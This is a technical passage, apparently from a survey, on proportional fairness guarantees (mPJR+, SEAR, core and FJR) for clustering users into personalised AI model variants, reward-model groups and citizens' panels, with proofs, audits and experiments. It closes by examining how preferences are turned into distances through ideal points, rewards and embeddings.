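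Under mPJR, the ℓ variants don't all have to suit the same member. This is a weakness if each person needs several good representatives, but it isn't always possible to require that some member be close to all ℓ. Take two users at 0 and two at 1, with k = 2, and let the available variants be at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each pair makes up a quota and is entitled to a variant at its own point, so the provider has to select the variants at 0 and 1. At radius 0.5, however, all four users approve both variants at 0.5, and no user has two selected variants within that distance. The stronger requirement therefore has no solution in this case.

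mPJR applies the same radius to everyone, so it compares one user's distances with another's, which the core never does. A provider who doubts that users' losses share a common scale has less reason to trust mPJR than to trust the core.

He and colleagues define a stronger condition, mPJR+, in which a group needs only one unchosen variant in common. For every unchosen variant c and every group of at least ℓ quotas, let r be the distance from c to the furthest member. Then X must contain at least ℓ variants that are each within r of some member. In the looser γ-mPJR+, each of these variants only has to be within γ · r of some member.

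An example of theirs with six users and k = 3 separates the two conditions. The quota is two users, and the provider has selected x₁, x₂ and x₃:

| | z | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| User 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| User 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| User 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Users 1 to 4 make up two quotas. Only z is within distance 1 of all four, so mPJR entitles them to one selected variant within distance 1 of at least one of them, and x₁ satisfies this. Under mPJR+, z alone is enough to entitle them to two such variants, but x₁ is the only one.

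Replacing x₁ with z resolves the complaint and gives every user a variant at distance 1. The four users still have only one variant near them, but the unchosen x₁ suits only three of them, which is enough for only one full quota. So mPJR+ guarantees a second variant to a group of two quotas only if an unchosen variant suits all its members.

Every selection that satisfies mPJR+ also satisfies mPJR. If a group agrees on ℓ candidates and X contains fewer than ℓ variants within r of its members, at least one of the agreed candidates was not chosen, and the group can use that candidate to object under mPJR+.

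### The Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule

A selection that satisfies mPJR+ always exists, and a fast algorithm finds one. Aziz and colleagues designed the algorithm, the Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule (SEAR), and He and colleagues proved that its selections satisfy the stronger condition. It gives users budgets, and every variant has the same price, n/k:

1. Give each user a budget of 1, and start with radius 0 and no open variants.
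2. For each unopened variant, add up the remaining budgets of the users within the current radius.
3. If any variant has at least n/k behind it, open the one with the most. Take exactly n/k in total from the users within the radius, divided among them in any way, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, increase the radius to the next distance between a user and a variant.
5. Stop when k variants are open.

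The users' budgets add up to n, which is exactly enough for k variants. In the example with sixty users at 0, the variant at 0 opens at radius 0 and costs those users half their money. At radius 1 they spend the other half on the variant at 1. The remaining thirty users can afford a variant only at radius 1000, when the variant at either 1000 or 2000 opens. Greedy Capture would mark all sixty users as served when the variant at 0 opened, so they could never help open another.

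Suppose SEAR's selection violated mPJR+ for a group of ℓ quotas whose members are all within r of an unchosen variant c. Up to radius r, the members could have spent money only on chosen variants within r of some member. There are at most ℓ − 1 of these, so the group spent at most (ℓ − 1) · n/k of a starting budget of at least ℓ · n/k. The remaining budget of at least n/k would have been enough for SEAR to open c before increasing the radius further, which contradicts c being unchosen.

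SEAR also matches Greedy Capture's guarantees for users who need only the nearest variant, including its core factor of 1 + √2. Kellerhals and Peters prove that mJR, the ℓ = 1 case of mPJR, implies all of these guarantees.

Aziz and colleagues originally bounded SEAR's running time by a multiple of k²n⁴, for n users, k variants and as many candidates as users. With 1,000 users and ten variants, that is about 10¹⁴ steps. Kraiczy and colleagues implement a variant of SEAR that takes time proportional to n² log n, or about ten million steps.

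SEAR gives users a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one variant must serve users at 0 and 10, and the catalogue contains 0, 5 and 10. SEAR needs both users' budgets, so it opens 5, the first variant whose ball reaches both. If the user at 10 claimed to be at 20, SEAR would open 10 instead.

Aziz and colleagues compared SEAR with k-means++ and an algorithm equivalent to Greedy Capture on four datasets, for k from 1 to 100. They measured the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre, its nearest k/2 centres and all k centres. The table gives the change relative to k-means++, with SEAR's figure first and Greedy Capture's second:

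| Data | Nearest centre | Nearest k/2 centres | All k centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale customers' spending | +664%, +112% | −10%, −12% | −63%, −55% |
| Hepatitis C patients and blood donors | +519%, +429% | −4%, −6% | −70%, −62% |
| Travellers' reviews | +8%, +5% | −8%, −7% | −13%, −9% |
| Wheat kernels | +23%, +8% | −1%, −1% | −4%, −1% |

SEAR did worst on all four datasets, sometimes by a wide margin, on the measure that matters when each user needs one variant. It was only slightly worse on the travel reviews, which are the closest of the four to data on preferences. The last column is weak evidence for SEAR because the distance to all k centres is lowest when every centre is near the average of the whole population, so an algorithm could score well on it while ignoring minorities.

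### Panels that need several members like you

Having several representatives per person clearly matters in sortition, the random selection of citizens for a panel. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) point out that a woman may want at least a few women on a panel without wanting it to consist entirely of women. They therefore measure how well a panel represents a person by the distance from that person to the q-th closest panel member, where q depends on the application.

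The average distance to all members would miss this. For a 40-year-old, a panel with members aged 20, 40, 40 and 60 has the same average age gap as one with members aged 30, 30, 50 and 50. With q = 2, the cost is 0 for the first panel and 10 for the second.

The core extends to this cost. A selection is in the α-q-core if, for every ℓ, no group of at least ℓ quotas could reduce every member's cost by a factor of more than α by switching to a set of at least q and at most ℓ alternatives. With q = 1, this is the ordinary α-core. With q = 2, the sixty users at 0 have a cost of 1000 under the selection 0, 1000 and 2000, because their second-nearest variant is at 1000. They make up two quotas, so they could propose 0 and 1, which would reduce their cost to 1. The 2-core therefore rules out this shortage of variants near 0, which the ordinary core allows.

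Kellerhals and Peters prove that any selection satisfying mPJR is in the 5-q-core for every q at once. Suppose a group of ℓ quotas proposes at most ℓ alternatives, and each member marks the q nearest of them. There are then enough marks that at least one alternative, c, is marked by q quotas of members. Among these members, let i be the one furthest from c and let j be any other. Let a and b be the costs of i and j under the proposal.

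Everyone in the smaller group is within a + 2b of j's q nearest alternatives, going through c and j. The group therefore agrees on q candidates at that radius, so mPJR guarantees q selected variants within a + 2b of some member. Since i is at most 2a from any member, i's present cost is at most 3a + 2b. Similarly, j is at most a + b from any member, so j's present cost is at most 2a + 3b. Whichever of i and j has the larger cost under the proposal can therefore reduce its cost by a factor of at most 5.

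Citizens' panels usually must also give everyone the same chance of selection. A simple random draw does this but can produce an arbitrarily bad panel. Ebadian and Micha's algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture, gives each person a share k/n of a seat and grows a ball around each person. When the remaining shares of the people in a ball add up to a whole seat, the algorithm deducts one seat from those shares and sets the ball aside. After k balls have used up all the shares, a lottery picks one person from each ball so that everyone's overall chance is exactly k/n. Every panel it can produce is in the 6-q-core for every q. Kellerhals and Peters show that a version designed for one chosen q achieves a factor of about 3.56 for that q.

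Ebadian and Micha tested panels of forty on data from a 1994 US census survey, using five characteristics such as sex, education and marital status. About 8.3% of the population matched on all five, enough to deserve three seats. In 36% of the trials with q = 3, a simple random draw gave this group too few seats, so its members could have reduced their cost to zero. Fair Greedy Capture kept the estimated α below 1.6 for every q. On British survey data with 250 characteristics, no more than 0.2% of people shared the same combination, and the simple draw never failed so badly. A simple random draw therefore seems least reliable when a population contains large groups of nearly identical people.

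A group too small for a seat on a single panel can get one over time if the panel's members rotate. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) gives the example of a four-seat panel for groups that make up a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of the population. The largest group gets two seats, the next gets one, and the two smallest take turns with the last seat. A provider could rotate its third variant between 1000 and 2000 in the same way, but at any given time fifteen users would be without a variant that suits them.

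### Why these conditions are harder to audit

An auditor can check the core by counting users, because adding another user who would gain can only strengthen a coalition. Under mPJR, adding a member can weaken a group's claim, because any selected variant near that person then counts toward the group's share. The auditor may therefore have to search many possible groups.

He and colleagues prove that verifying mPJR is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no polynomial-time method can always determine whether one exists unless P = NP. Their proof translates elections into distances, placing each voter at distance 1 from the candidates they approve and distance 2 from the others. At any radius of at least 1 but less than 2, the candidates within that radius of a voter are exactly the ones the voter approves. Other researchers had already shown that the corresponding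 audit for elections is coNP-complete.

For mPJR+, polynomial time is enough. The auditor takes each unchosen variant c and each radius r, and looks for the group within r of c that minimises

(number of selected variants within r of some member) − (number of members) ÷ (n/k).

The selection fails if this value is ever −1 or lower. Known algorithms can minimise functions of this kind in polynomial time, but they are slow. The audit needs up to m × n such minimisations for m candidates. Checking one value of ℓ at a time doesn't help, because that version of the problem is coNP-complete, as He and colleagues show.

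A different method is practical when k is small. For each subset Y of the selected variants, the auditor counts the users who are within r of c but further than r from every selected variant outside Y. These users have at most |Y| selected variants near them, so the selection fails if they make up |Y| + 1 quotas. In the example with sixty users at 0, if c = 1, r = 1 and Y contains only the variant at 0, the auditor counts all sixty users. They make up two quotas, so the audit finds the violation. The auditor has to check 2ᵏ subsets, which is eight when k = 3 but over a billion when k = 30.

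For larger k, He and colleagues propose Default Coalitions mPJR+, or DC-mPJR+, which checks only one group for each unchosen variant c and each ℓ. That group consists of the users closest to c, just enough to make up ℓ quotas, plus any who tie for last place. The table compares the worst-case running times, ignoring constant factors, with a rough number of steps for 1,000 users, 1,000 candidates and ten variants:

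| Audit | Running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| mPJR+ by repeated minimisation | At least m · n⁴ · k | Over 10¹⁶ |
| mPJR+ by subsets | m · n · log n · 2ᵏ | 10¹⁰ |
| DC-mPJR+ | m · n · log n + m · n · k | 2 × 10⁷ |

A selection that fails DC-mPJR+ also fails mPJR+. One that satisfies DC-mPJR+ with a factor of γ satisfies mPJR+ with a factor of γ + 2. To see why, take any group of ℓ quotas of users whose furthest member is at distance r from c. The ℓ quotas of users closest to c are also within r of it, and ℓ selected variants are each within γr of at least one of these users. Every member of the first group is therefore within (γ + 2)r of each of those variants, since the distance is at most r to c, r from there to a user in the second group, and γr from that user to the variant. Passing the fast audit exactly (γ = 1) therefore guarantees 3-mPJR+.

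A selection can pass the check and still violate mPJR. In another example with six users and k = 3, everyone is at distance 1 from two unchosen variants, a and b. Users 1 to 4 are also at distance 1 from the selected x₁, user 5 from x₂ and user 6 from x₃, and all other distances between users and variants are 2. Because of the ties, the group closest to a contains all six users, and it has three selected variants within 1, so the selection passes. But users 1 to 4 are all within 1 of a, b and x₁, and only x₁ was selected, which violates mPJR. Every user is as close to a selected variant as possible, so this violation matters only if it matters whether users have a second representative.

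He and colleagues tested whether the restricted audit is too lenient. They generated clusters of 20 to 100 points in a square, chose five centres at random, and repeated this 50,000 times for each combination of settings. Across settings, 10.3% to 49.4% of the selections satisfied mPJR+ and 10.5% to 54.4% satisfied DC-mPJR+. The restricted audit caught most of the violations in these small artificial examples. Since the centres were random, the results don't show how often k-means would pass on real data.

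## When a user's loss depends on who shares the variant

The distance model assumes that a variant stays the same whoever uses it. This assumption fails when the provider trains each variant on the pooled data of its own users. Of the ninety users in the earlier example, thirty are at 0, thirty at 10, and fifteen each at 1000 and 2000. If each group gets a reward model fitted to its members' comparisons, adding the users at 1000 to the group at 0 shifts that group's model away from what the original thirty want. A fixed variant at 0 would serve those thirty equally well whether or not the others joined.

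*Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) extends proportional fairness to this situation. Its main example is clustered federated learning, in which participants form groups and each group trains a joint model without pooling their raw data. Participants want the others in their group to have similar data, so that the joint model is accurate on their own data. Earlier work let a central party choose each group's model, as in ordinary clustering. Caragiannis and colleagues object that this goes against the federated setting.

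### Maximum and average loss

In non-centroid clustering, the provider divides the n users into at most k groups and chooses no centres. A user's loss in a group S depends on the distances to the other members. Caragiannis and colleagues study two versions:

- Maximum loss is the distance to the furthest member, max { d(i, j) : j in S }.
- Average loss is the average distance to everyone in the group, (1/|S|) · Σ d(i, j), including the user's own distance of zero.

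The total k-means loss is the same whether we compute it from distances to a centre or from distances between members. If three users are at 0 and one is at 4, their squared distances from the mean add up to 12. The squared distances between all pairs add up to 48, which divided by the group size of 4 is also 12. An individual user's loss, however, can depend on which distances we use. The three users at 0 are each 1 away from the mean, but under maximum loss all four users have a loss of 4.

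A division into groups is in the α-core if no set of at least n/k users could form a new group that cuts every member's loss by more than a factor of α. Counting the users who would gain is not enough to audit this, because each added member may raise the others' losses. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time method can estimate the smallest α for a given division to within a constant factor.

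### Greedy Capture without latecomers

Ordinary Greedy Capture lets an open ball keep growing and lets users move to the nearest variant at the end, and both steps can greatly increase users' losses here. When variants are available only at the four occupied positions, the ball around 10 eventually takes in the users at 1000 and 2000. The maximum loss of the thirty users at 10 then rises from 0 to 1990, and they could return it to 0 by leaving together.

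Caragiannis and colleagues therefore change the algorithm:

1. Grow a ball around every ungrouped user at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains a quota of ungrouped users, make exactly that many of them a group and stop the ball.
3. Continue with the remaining users. If fewer than a quota are left, they form the last group.

Nobody joins a finished group or changes groups later. For the ninety users, this produces one group at 0, one at 10, and one that combines the users at 1000 and 2000.

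Under maximum loss, the result is always in the 2-core. Suppose a coalition S wants to leave, and let i be the first of its members to enter a group. That group came from a ball of radius R, so by the triangle inequality i's loss in it is at most 2R. All of S was still ungrouped just before then, so if every member of S had been less than R from i, a ball around i would have captured a quota earlier. So i's loss in S would be at least R, and leaving would at most halve i's current loss.

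The same argument gives a much weaker guarantee under average loss. If the quota is q users, i's average loss in the present group is at most (2 − 3/q) · R. But a coalition may contain only one member as far as R from i, which makes i's average loss in the coalition as low as R/q. The guarantee is therefore a factor of 2q − 3, or 57 for a quota of thirty. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm's factor grows in proportion to the quota, and they don't know whether some other method achieves a constant factor. If a coalition needs two quotas of users to object, the factor falls to 4.

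### Cycles of groups

Under average loss, the exact core can be empty even when all users lie on a line. In an example adapted from Caragiannis and colleagues, one user is at 0, 24 are at 2, 24 are at 3 and one is at 1,000,000. There are two groups, so the quota is 25. Anyone who shares a group with the distant user would prefer a group without that user.

- Suppose the user at 0 is with the 24 users at 2, who each have a loss of 0.08. They can halve it by leaving the user at 0 behind and taking in one user from 3.
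- The user at 0 and the other 23 users at 3 are now stuck with the distant user. They can form a group with the user who left, whose loss falls from 0.96 to 0.12.
- The user at 0 now has a loss of 2.88 and can reduce it to 1.92 by going back to the 24 users at 2, who are now the ones stuck with the distant user.

This restores the first division, and every other division also has a blocking coalition. Caragiannis and colleagues use a different example to show that no factor below (1 + √3)/2, about 1.366, is always achievable for average loss.

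Maximum loss behaves better on a line, where the exact core is never empty. The provider repeatedly takes the quota of remaining users who fit into the shortest interval. Whether this held in every space remained open until Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025), in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty*, found a counterexample with nine users and three groups. One user is very far from everybody. The others are a, b, c and g, and two pairs P and Q, each of which shares a point. Five possible groups of three matter:

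| Possible group | Maximum loss of its members | Who prefers it to the group in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| g, a and b | 1 for a, 2 for g and b | |
| Q and b | 1.741 | b |
| Q and c | 1.516 | Q |
| P and c | 1.320 | c |
| P and a | 1.149 | P |

User a prefers the first group to the last. The losses fall from 2 to 1 in five steps of equal ratio, so each change improves someone's loss by a factor of 2^(1/5), about 1.149. Bredereck and colleagues checked every way of dividing the nine users and found a blocking coalition for every α below this number. They also used a computer search to find nine points in the plane that give a slightly smaller bound, 1.138. In June 2026, Cookson, Deltl and Oh still listed 2^(1/5) and 2 as the best known lower and upper bounds for maximum loss in general spaces.

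### Fully justified representation

Caragiannis and colleagues also adapt a weaker guarantee from committee elections, called fully justified representation (FJR). A division satisfies α-FJR if there is no set S that meets the quota with

α · (largest loss of any member in the new group S) < (smallest present loss of any member of S).

Under the core, a new group can object if each member would have a lower loss than they do now. FJR also requires every member's new loss to be below the lowest present loss in the group.

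There is always a division that satisfies FJR exactly. To build it, the provider considers all groups of ungrouped users that meet the quota, picks the one whose largest loss is smallest, and repeats this until too few users remain. Suppose a set S could object to the result, and let i be the first of its members to enter a group. All of S was available when i's group was picked, so the largest loss in that group is no higher than the largest loss in S would be. The same is true of i's own loss, so the objection fails.

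The proof doesn't use distances or the triangle inequality, so it holds when a user's loss is any function of the group. At this level of generality, even an approximate core may not exist. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with three people who each want to be in a pair and a fourth whom nobody can tolerate. The first person prefers the second, the second prefers the third, and the third prefers the first. However the four are divided into two groups, some coalition exists whose members would all gain by an infinite factor.

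This generality is useful because distances between users don't account for the amount of data. Suppose estimating one user's preferences from that user's comparisons gives an expected squared error of N, and a group's model is the average of its members' estimates. The thirty users at 0 would have an error of N/30 on their own. If the thirty at 10 join them, the error from noise falls to N/60, but the model's expected position moves to 5, which adds 25. Merging therefore helps both groups if N is above 1,500. Under maximum loss, an extra member can never help anyone.

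*Model-sharing Games* (2020) finds the same pattern in a simplified model of federated learning. The only stable arrangement is for everybody to train together when each participant has few data points, and to train alone when each has many. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) also doesn't assume that merging groups always lowers losses. It mainly requires that no participant can gain by switching groups on their own, so a large set of users could still gain by leaving together.

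FJR is a weak protection, though. In the example with fifty users, the division that puts all 48 users at 2 and 3 together satisfies it. Each of them has an average loss of 0.5, while the user at 0 shares a group with the distant user and has a loss of 500,000. If the 24 users at 2 formed a group with the user at 0, all 25 would gain, since their losses would fall to 0.08 and that user's to 1.92. But this isn't an objection under FJR, because 1.92 is more than 0.5. Like mPJR, FJR needs a common scale of dissatisfaction.

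Finding the best group at each step is NP-hard even for maximum and average loss. The modified Greedy Capture is fast, and the division it produces satisfies both 2-FJR for maximum loss and 4-FJR for average loss. A similar procedure audits any division. It repeatedly finds a compact group, compares the two sides of the FJR condition, and removes only the member with the smallest current loss before searching again. The largest ratio it finds is within a factor of 2 of the true value for maximum loss and 4 for average loss.

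### Caring about both the variant and the group

When a teacher assigns project groups, students care about the topic and about who else is in the group. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2025), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, give this example for what they call semi-centroid clustering. They also suggest that participants in federated learning may want a model that works on their own data and fellow members whom they can trust. The provider now chooses both the groups and a variant for each group. If v(i, x) measures how badly variant x suits user i, and m(i, j) is the distance between two users, the loss is

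v(i, x) + max { m(i, j) : j in the group }.

A coalition that meets the quota can now propose a new group together with a variant for it.

The two parts of the loss can favor different groupings. Suppose users a and b are 1 apart and c is a large distance p from both. Very far away, e and f are 1 apart and d is p from both. There are three groups, so two users meet the quota, and any user's point is available as a variant. If only fellow members matter, a and b must be together, and so must e and f. That leaves c and d sharing a variant that is very far from at least one of them. Suppose it is far from c, and the variant for a and b is at a's point. If only the variant matters, b and c will want one at b's point, because b's loss would fall from 1 to 0 and c's from an enormous distance to p. As p grows, no division keeps the approximation factor bounded for both kinds of loss, even though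 both use the same distances. An algorithm for the core therefore needs the weight of each part as input.

Cookson, Shah and Yu's algorithm has two phases:

1. Among the ungrouped users, repeatedly find the group of at least a quota, and the variant for it, with the smallest possible largest loss. Record that largest loss as r.
2. Let each user consider moving. A user may enter another group only if this leaves each of its original members with a loss of at most 1.5 times that group's r. The user moves only if the new group guarantees a lower loss than 1.5 times the r of the old one.

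The second phase is a compromise between ordinary Greedy Capture, where anyone may move, and the version for groups, where nobody may move. Everyone's final loss is at most 1.5 times the r of their first group.

The result is always in the 3-core. Suppose there is a proposal for a coalition S to share a variant y, and it would cut every member's loss by a factor of more than 3. Let i be the member who entered a group first, and let r be that group's recorded loss. Let j be the member with the largest loss under the proposal. That loss is at least r, since otherwise the first phase would have chosen S and y. User i's current loss is at most 1.5r, so i's loss under the proposal is below 0.5r.

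- If j was in i's first group, j's present loss is at most 1.5r, and j gains by a factor of at most 1.5.
- If j was allowed to move to that group, the triangle inequality limits j's present loss to the proposed loss plus 1.5r + 0.5r. Since the proposed loss is at least r, j gains by a factor of at most 3.
- If j was not allowed to move there, j must be more than 0.5r from i. But then i's loss in S would also be above 0.5r, which is a contradiction.

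Solving the first phase exactly is NP-hard. Cookson, Shah and Yu approximate it by running the changed Greedy Capture for each variant x, with the distance m(i, j) + v(i, x) + v(j, x), until it produces its first group. The best of these groups has a largest loss of at most four times the minimum. With this approximation, and an allowance of about 1.18 instead of 1.5 in the second phase, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees a factor of 3 + 2√3, about 6.46.

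If the distances between users are all zero, only the variant matters and the problem becomes ordinary clustering. The lower bound of 2.1508 for a fixed catalogue therefore applies here too. In the table, q is the quota in whole users:

| Loss | Core factor that some division always achieves | No smaller core factor is always possible than | Core factor in polynomial time | FJR factor in polynomial time |
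|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance to members | 2 | 1.149 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance to members | 2q − 3 | 1.366 | 2q − 3 | 4 |
| Variant plus maximum distance | 3 | 2.1508 | 6.46 | 4 |

A provider may not know how much users care about each part of the loss. Suppose both parts use the same distances, with a weight of λ on the distance to the furthest group member and 1 − λ on the distance to the variant. Cookson, Shah and Yu run the changed Greedy Capture and give each group the variant nearest to the user at the centre of its ball. This guarantees a core factor of 2/λ, which is 4 for equal weights but grows without limit as λ approaches 0. The same division satisfies 5-FJR for every λ, so the provider can guarantee this without knowing λ.

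Requiring groups of equal size weakens the guarantee. No such division can guarantee a core factor below 1/√λ, which is 10 when fellow members make up 1% of the weight (λ = 0.01).

### Experiments with flowers, patients and census records

Caragiannis and colleagues compared the modified Greedy Capture with k-means++ and k-medoids, which minimises the total distance to centres that are themselves data points. They used the iris and diabetes data from Chen and colleagues' experiments, and census records of 32,561 people with features such as age, education and working hours. Computing exact core and FJR factors is slow, so for the diabetes and census data they used 40 samples of 100 people each.

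Greedy Capture came much closer than the standard methods to the core and to FJR on all three datasets, under both maximum and average loss, and its FJR factor stayed very close to 1. Its k-means objective, k-medoids objective and average distance within groups were higher than those of the standard methods, but always less than twice as high.

When loss was the ordinary distance to a centre, Chen and colleagues had found k-means++ more proportional than Greedy Capture on the iris and diabetes data. A likely reason for the reversal is that k-means++ puts outlying points into whichever group is nearest. This doesn't hurt the other members if their losses depend only on the centre, but it raises all their losses if those depend on the furthest member.

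Cookson, Shah and Yu used the same three sources, with a larger census file of 48,842 records, and varied the number of groups from 5 to 25 and λ from 0.1 to 0.9. They tested the algorithm with the 2/λ guarantee and another that begins with ordinary Greedy Capture and then allows limited moves. Both stayed close to a factor of 1 for the core and FJR. k-means++ did far worse, especially with many groups or a small λ, and the axes on the plots of core factors go up to about 16 for the census data and 12 for the other two sources. k-medoids was almost as fair as the new algorithms when λ was small. The new algorithms did slightly worse on the standard objectives, and the differences were smallest when there were many groups or λ was small. They recommend k-medoids or the algorithm with limited moves. They didn't test the algorithm with the 6.46 guarantee.

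With 100 people and 25 groups, a quota is only four people, so these results are weak evidence about coalitions of thousands. Nobody trained a model for any of the groups. The experiments also assume that people with similar personal characteristics want to be together, but this similarity may be a poor guide to whose feedback would improve whose model.

### Reward models, policies and personas

None of these papers says which loss suits which kind of AI variant, but the way a provider makes each kind suggests an answer.

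Training a separate reward model on each group's comparisons fits non-centroid clustering. Average loss seems more accurate here than maximum loss, because one unusual member of a large group supplies only a small share of the comparisons. The model's error on each user's held-out comparisons would be an even better measure, because it also reflects how much data the group has. That error need not be determined by any distance, so FJR is the only one of these guarantees that would still apply. Users who arrive after training ends don't affect the model, so the right loss for them is the ordinary distance to a fixed variant.

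The combined loss is appropriate when a group shares a fine-tuned policy that the provider keeps training on the group's feedback. Each user's loss then depends on how well the present policy suits them and on the other members, whose feedback influences what the policy will become. The weight λ in this case depends on how strongly new feedback changes the policy, which the provider may know better than the users do.

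A persona defined by a fixed prompt fits the original distance model. Its wording doesn't change when more people choose it, so users can move freely to the nearest persona, and ordinary Greedy Capture keeps its guarantee. The distance model no longer fits if the provider rewrites the prompt in response to ratings from the persona's users.

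## Turning preferences into distances

The guarantees so far start from distances the provider already knows. In practice, the provider has people's choices between pairs of responses, their ratings or rankings, or opinions they wrote in their own words, and has to turn these into distances.

The accuracy required of the distances depends on the guarantee. Auditing the exact core only requires that each user's distances rank the variants in that user's order of preference. For larger α, the ratios between a user's distances must also be accurate. mPJR+ and the transferable core also require all users' distances to be on the same scale.

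### Ideal points

In an ideal-point model, each user has a favourite position in some space and likes a response less the further it is from there. Political scientists have long used such models to infer legislators' positions from their votes. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, apply one to written opinions. An embedding turns each text into a list of numbers, and they suppose that only some directions in the resulting space carry the author's stance. Let u be the part of a user's own text that lies in those directions, and x the same part of another statement. The user's utility from the statement is then

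U(x) = −‖u − x‖².

A user choosing between statements x and y picks x with probability 1/(1 + e^(U(y) − U(x))). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models to comparisons. The user chooses a statement at distance 1 over one at distance 2 about 95% of the time.

The utility uses squared distance, but the loss in a clustering guarantee shouldn't, because squared distances can violate the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The provider can use the distance itself as the loss, since that puts the statements in the same order. A factor of α between distances is then a factor of α² between utilities, so Greedy Capture's factor of 2.4142 becomes 5.83.

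Ideal points seem natural for tone, length or political stance, where people want different amounts of the same thing. They suit accuracy less well, because everybody wants more of it. If the catalogue is fixed, a provider can account for this by adding a penalty h(c) to every user's distance from a weak variant c. The triangle inequality still holds, because the penalty works like a dead-end road of length h(c) that everyone must travel to reach c.

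### From rewards to distances

Reward models produce scores, and Kraiczy and colleagues make an assumption under which scores and distances are interchangeable. For a given prompt, each user has a vector φ and each response has a vector ψ, all of length 1. The user's reward is the dot product r = φ · ψ, which lies between −1 and 1. They also assume that for every user there is an ideal response with ψ = φ, which earns a reward of exactly 1. The squared distance between the two vectors is

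‖φ − ψ‖² = ‖φ‖² + ‖ψ‖² − 2φ · ψ = 2 − 2r.

A higher reward therefore always means a shorter distance, and because this is ordinary straight-line distance, the triangle inequality holds.

Now take a selection X in the α-core, an unchosen variant y, and any group that meets the quota. At least one member i has a loss of at most α · d(i, y). Squaring both sides and substituting gives

1 − rᵢ(X) ≤ α² · (1 − rᵢ(y)),

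where rᵢ(X) is the member's reward from the best selected variant. So somebody in the group falls short of a perfect reward by at most α² times as much as under the rival. If the rival would give every member 0.95, the shortfall is 0.05. At α = 2, it can grow to 0.20, so some member is sure of at least 0.80. At α = 1 + √2, the guaranteed reward is about 0.71.

| Rival's reward for every member | Guaranteed at α = 2 | Guaranteed at α = 1 + √2 | Greedy Capture, using angles |
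|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.17 | 0.02 |

The guarantee weakens quickly as the rival's reward falls. At α = 2, it adds nothing once the rival's reward is 0.5 or less, because no reward can be below −1. It also covers only one member of the group, and the others may get less.

The last column uses the angle between two vectors as the distance. Angles also obey the triangle inequality, and they rank all user-variant pairs in the same order as straight-line distances. Greedy Capture depends only on that order, so it opens the same variants either way, and its factor of 1 + √2 also applies to angles. This gives a slightly better bound on the reward. But Greedy Capture's lower factor of 2 for Euclidean space doesn't carry over, because its proof places a variant beyond y on the line from x, which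 is outside the sphere of unit vectors.

A model variant has to answer many prompts. If the provider tests the variants on m prompts, it can join a user's m vectors end to end and divide by √m, which again gives a vector of length 1. It can do the same with the vectors of each variant's responses. The dot product of a user's joined vector and a variant's is then the average reward over the m prompts, so the formulas hold with average rewards in place of r.

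These distances depend on a perfect response having a reward of exactly 1, which comparisons can't establish. Under Bradley–Terry, only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose a user's reward is 0.95 for a rival and 0.80 for the best selected variant. The shortfalls are 0.05 and 0.20, and the distances differ by a factor of 2. If the fitted model scores everything 0.5 lower, the shortfalls become 0.55 and 0.70, and the factor falls to 1.13. A coalition of such users could block at α = 1.5 with the first set of scores but not with the second.

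Vectors of unequal length cause a worse problem. A user at (1, 0) gives rewards of 1 and 3 to responses at (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the user prefers the second response, but the first is at distance 0 and the second at distance 2. The provider can restore the order by adding a coordinate to every vector, set to zero for users and chosen for responses so that they all have the length of the longest, M. The squared distance is then ‖φ‖² + M² − 2r, which puts the first response at distance √8 and the second at 2. But the ratio of distances now depends on M, so adding one response with a very long vector pushes all the ratios towards 1 and makes blocking harder, even if users' rewards for the other responses stay the same. Neither problem affects the exact core as long as the distances preserve each user's order of preference.

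### Embeddings that follow the wording

As a shortcut, the provider could embed what each user writes with an ordinary text embedding model and treat distances between texts as distances between preferences. Blair and colleagues tested whether this works on 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three datasets come from surveys (two on abortion and one on chatbot personalisation), three from the platform Remesh, and five from Polis, a platform where participants vote on each other's comments.

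The test uses triplets of a participant's own text, a statement that the participant rated higher, and one that they rated lower. An embedding gets a triplet right if the participant's text is more similar to the higher-rated statement than to the lower-rated one, so guessing would score 50%. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors. Four standard embedding models scored between 57.8% and 65.2%. On the platforms with agree/disagree votes, participants approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth.

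So the embeddings contain some information about preferences, but possibly only because people who agree tend to use the same words. For unit vectors, cosine similarity is an equally weighted sum of a part due to stance and a part due to everything else, such as topic and style. To separate the two parts, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' statements, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. In one example, a participant wants something to be legal and religion kept out of politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" gave a statement with a similarity of 0.87 to the original, higher than the 0.82 for a faithful paraphrase.

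On 875 of these harder triplets, accuracy fell to between 6.3% and 48.3%. Three of the four models usually placed people closer to their opponents than to their allies when the opponents used the same words.

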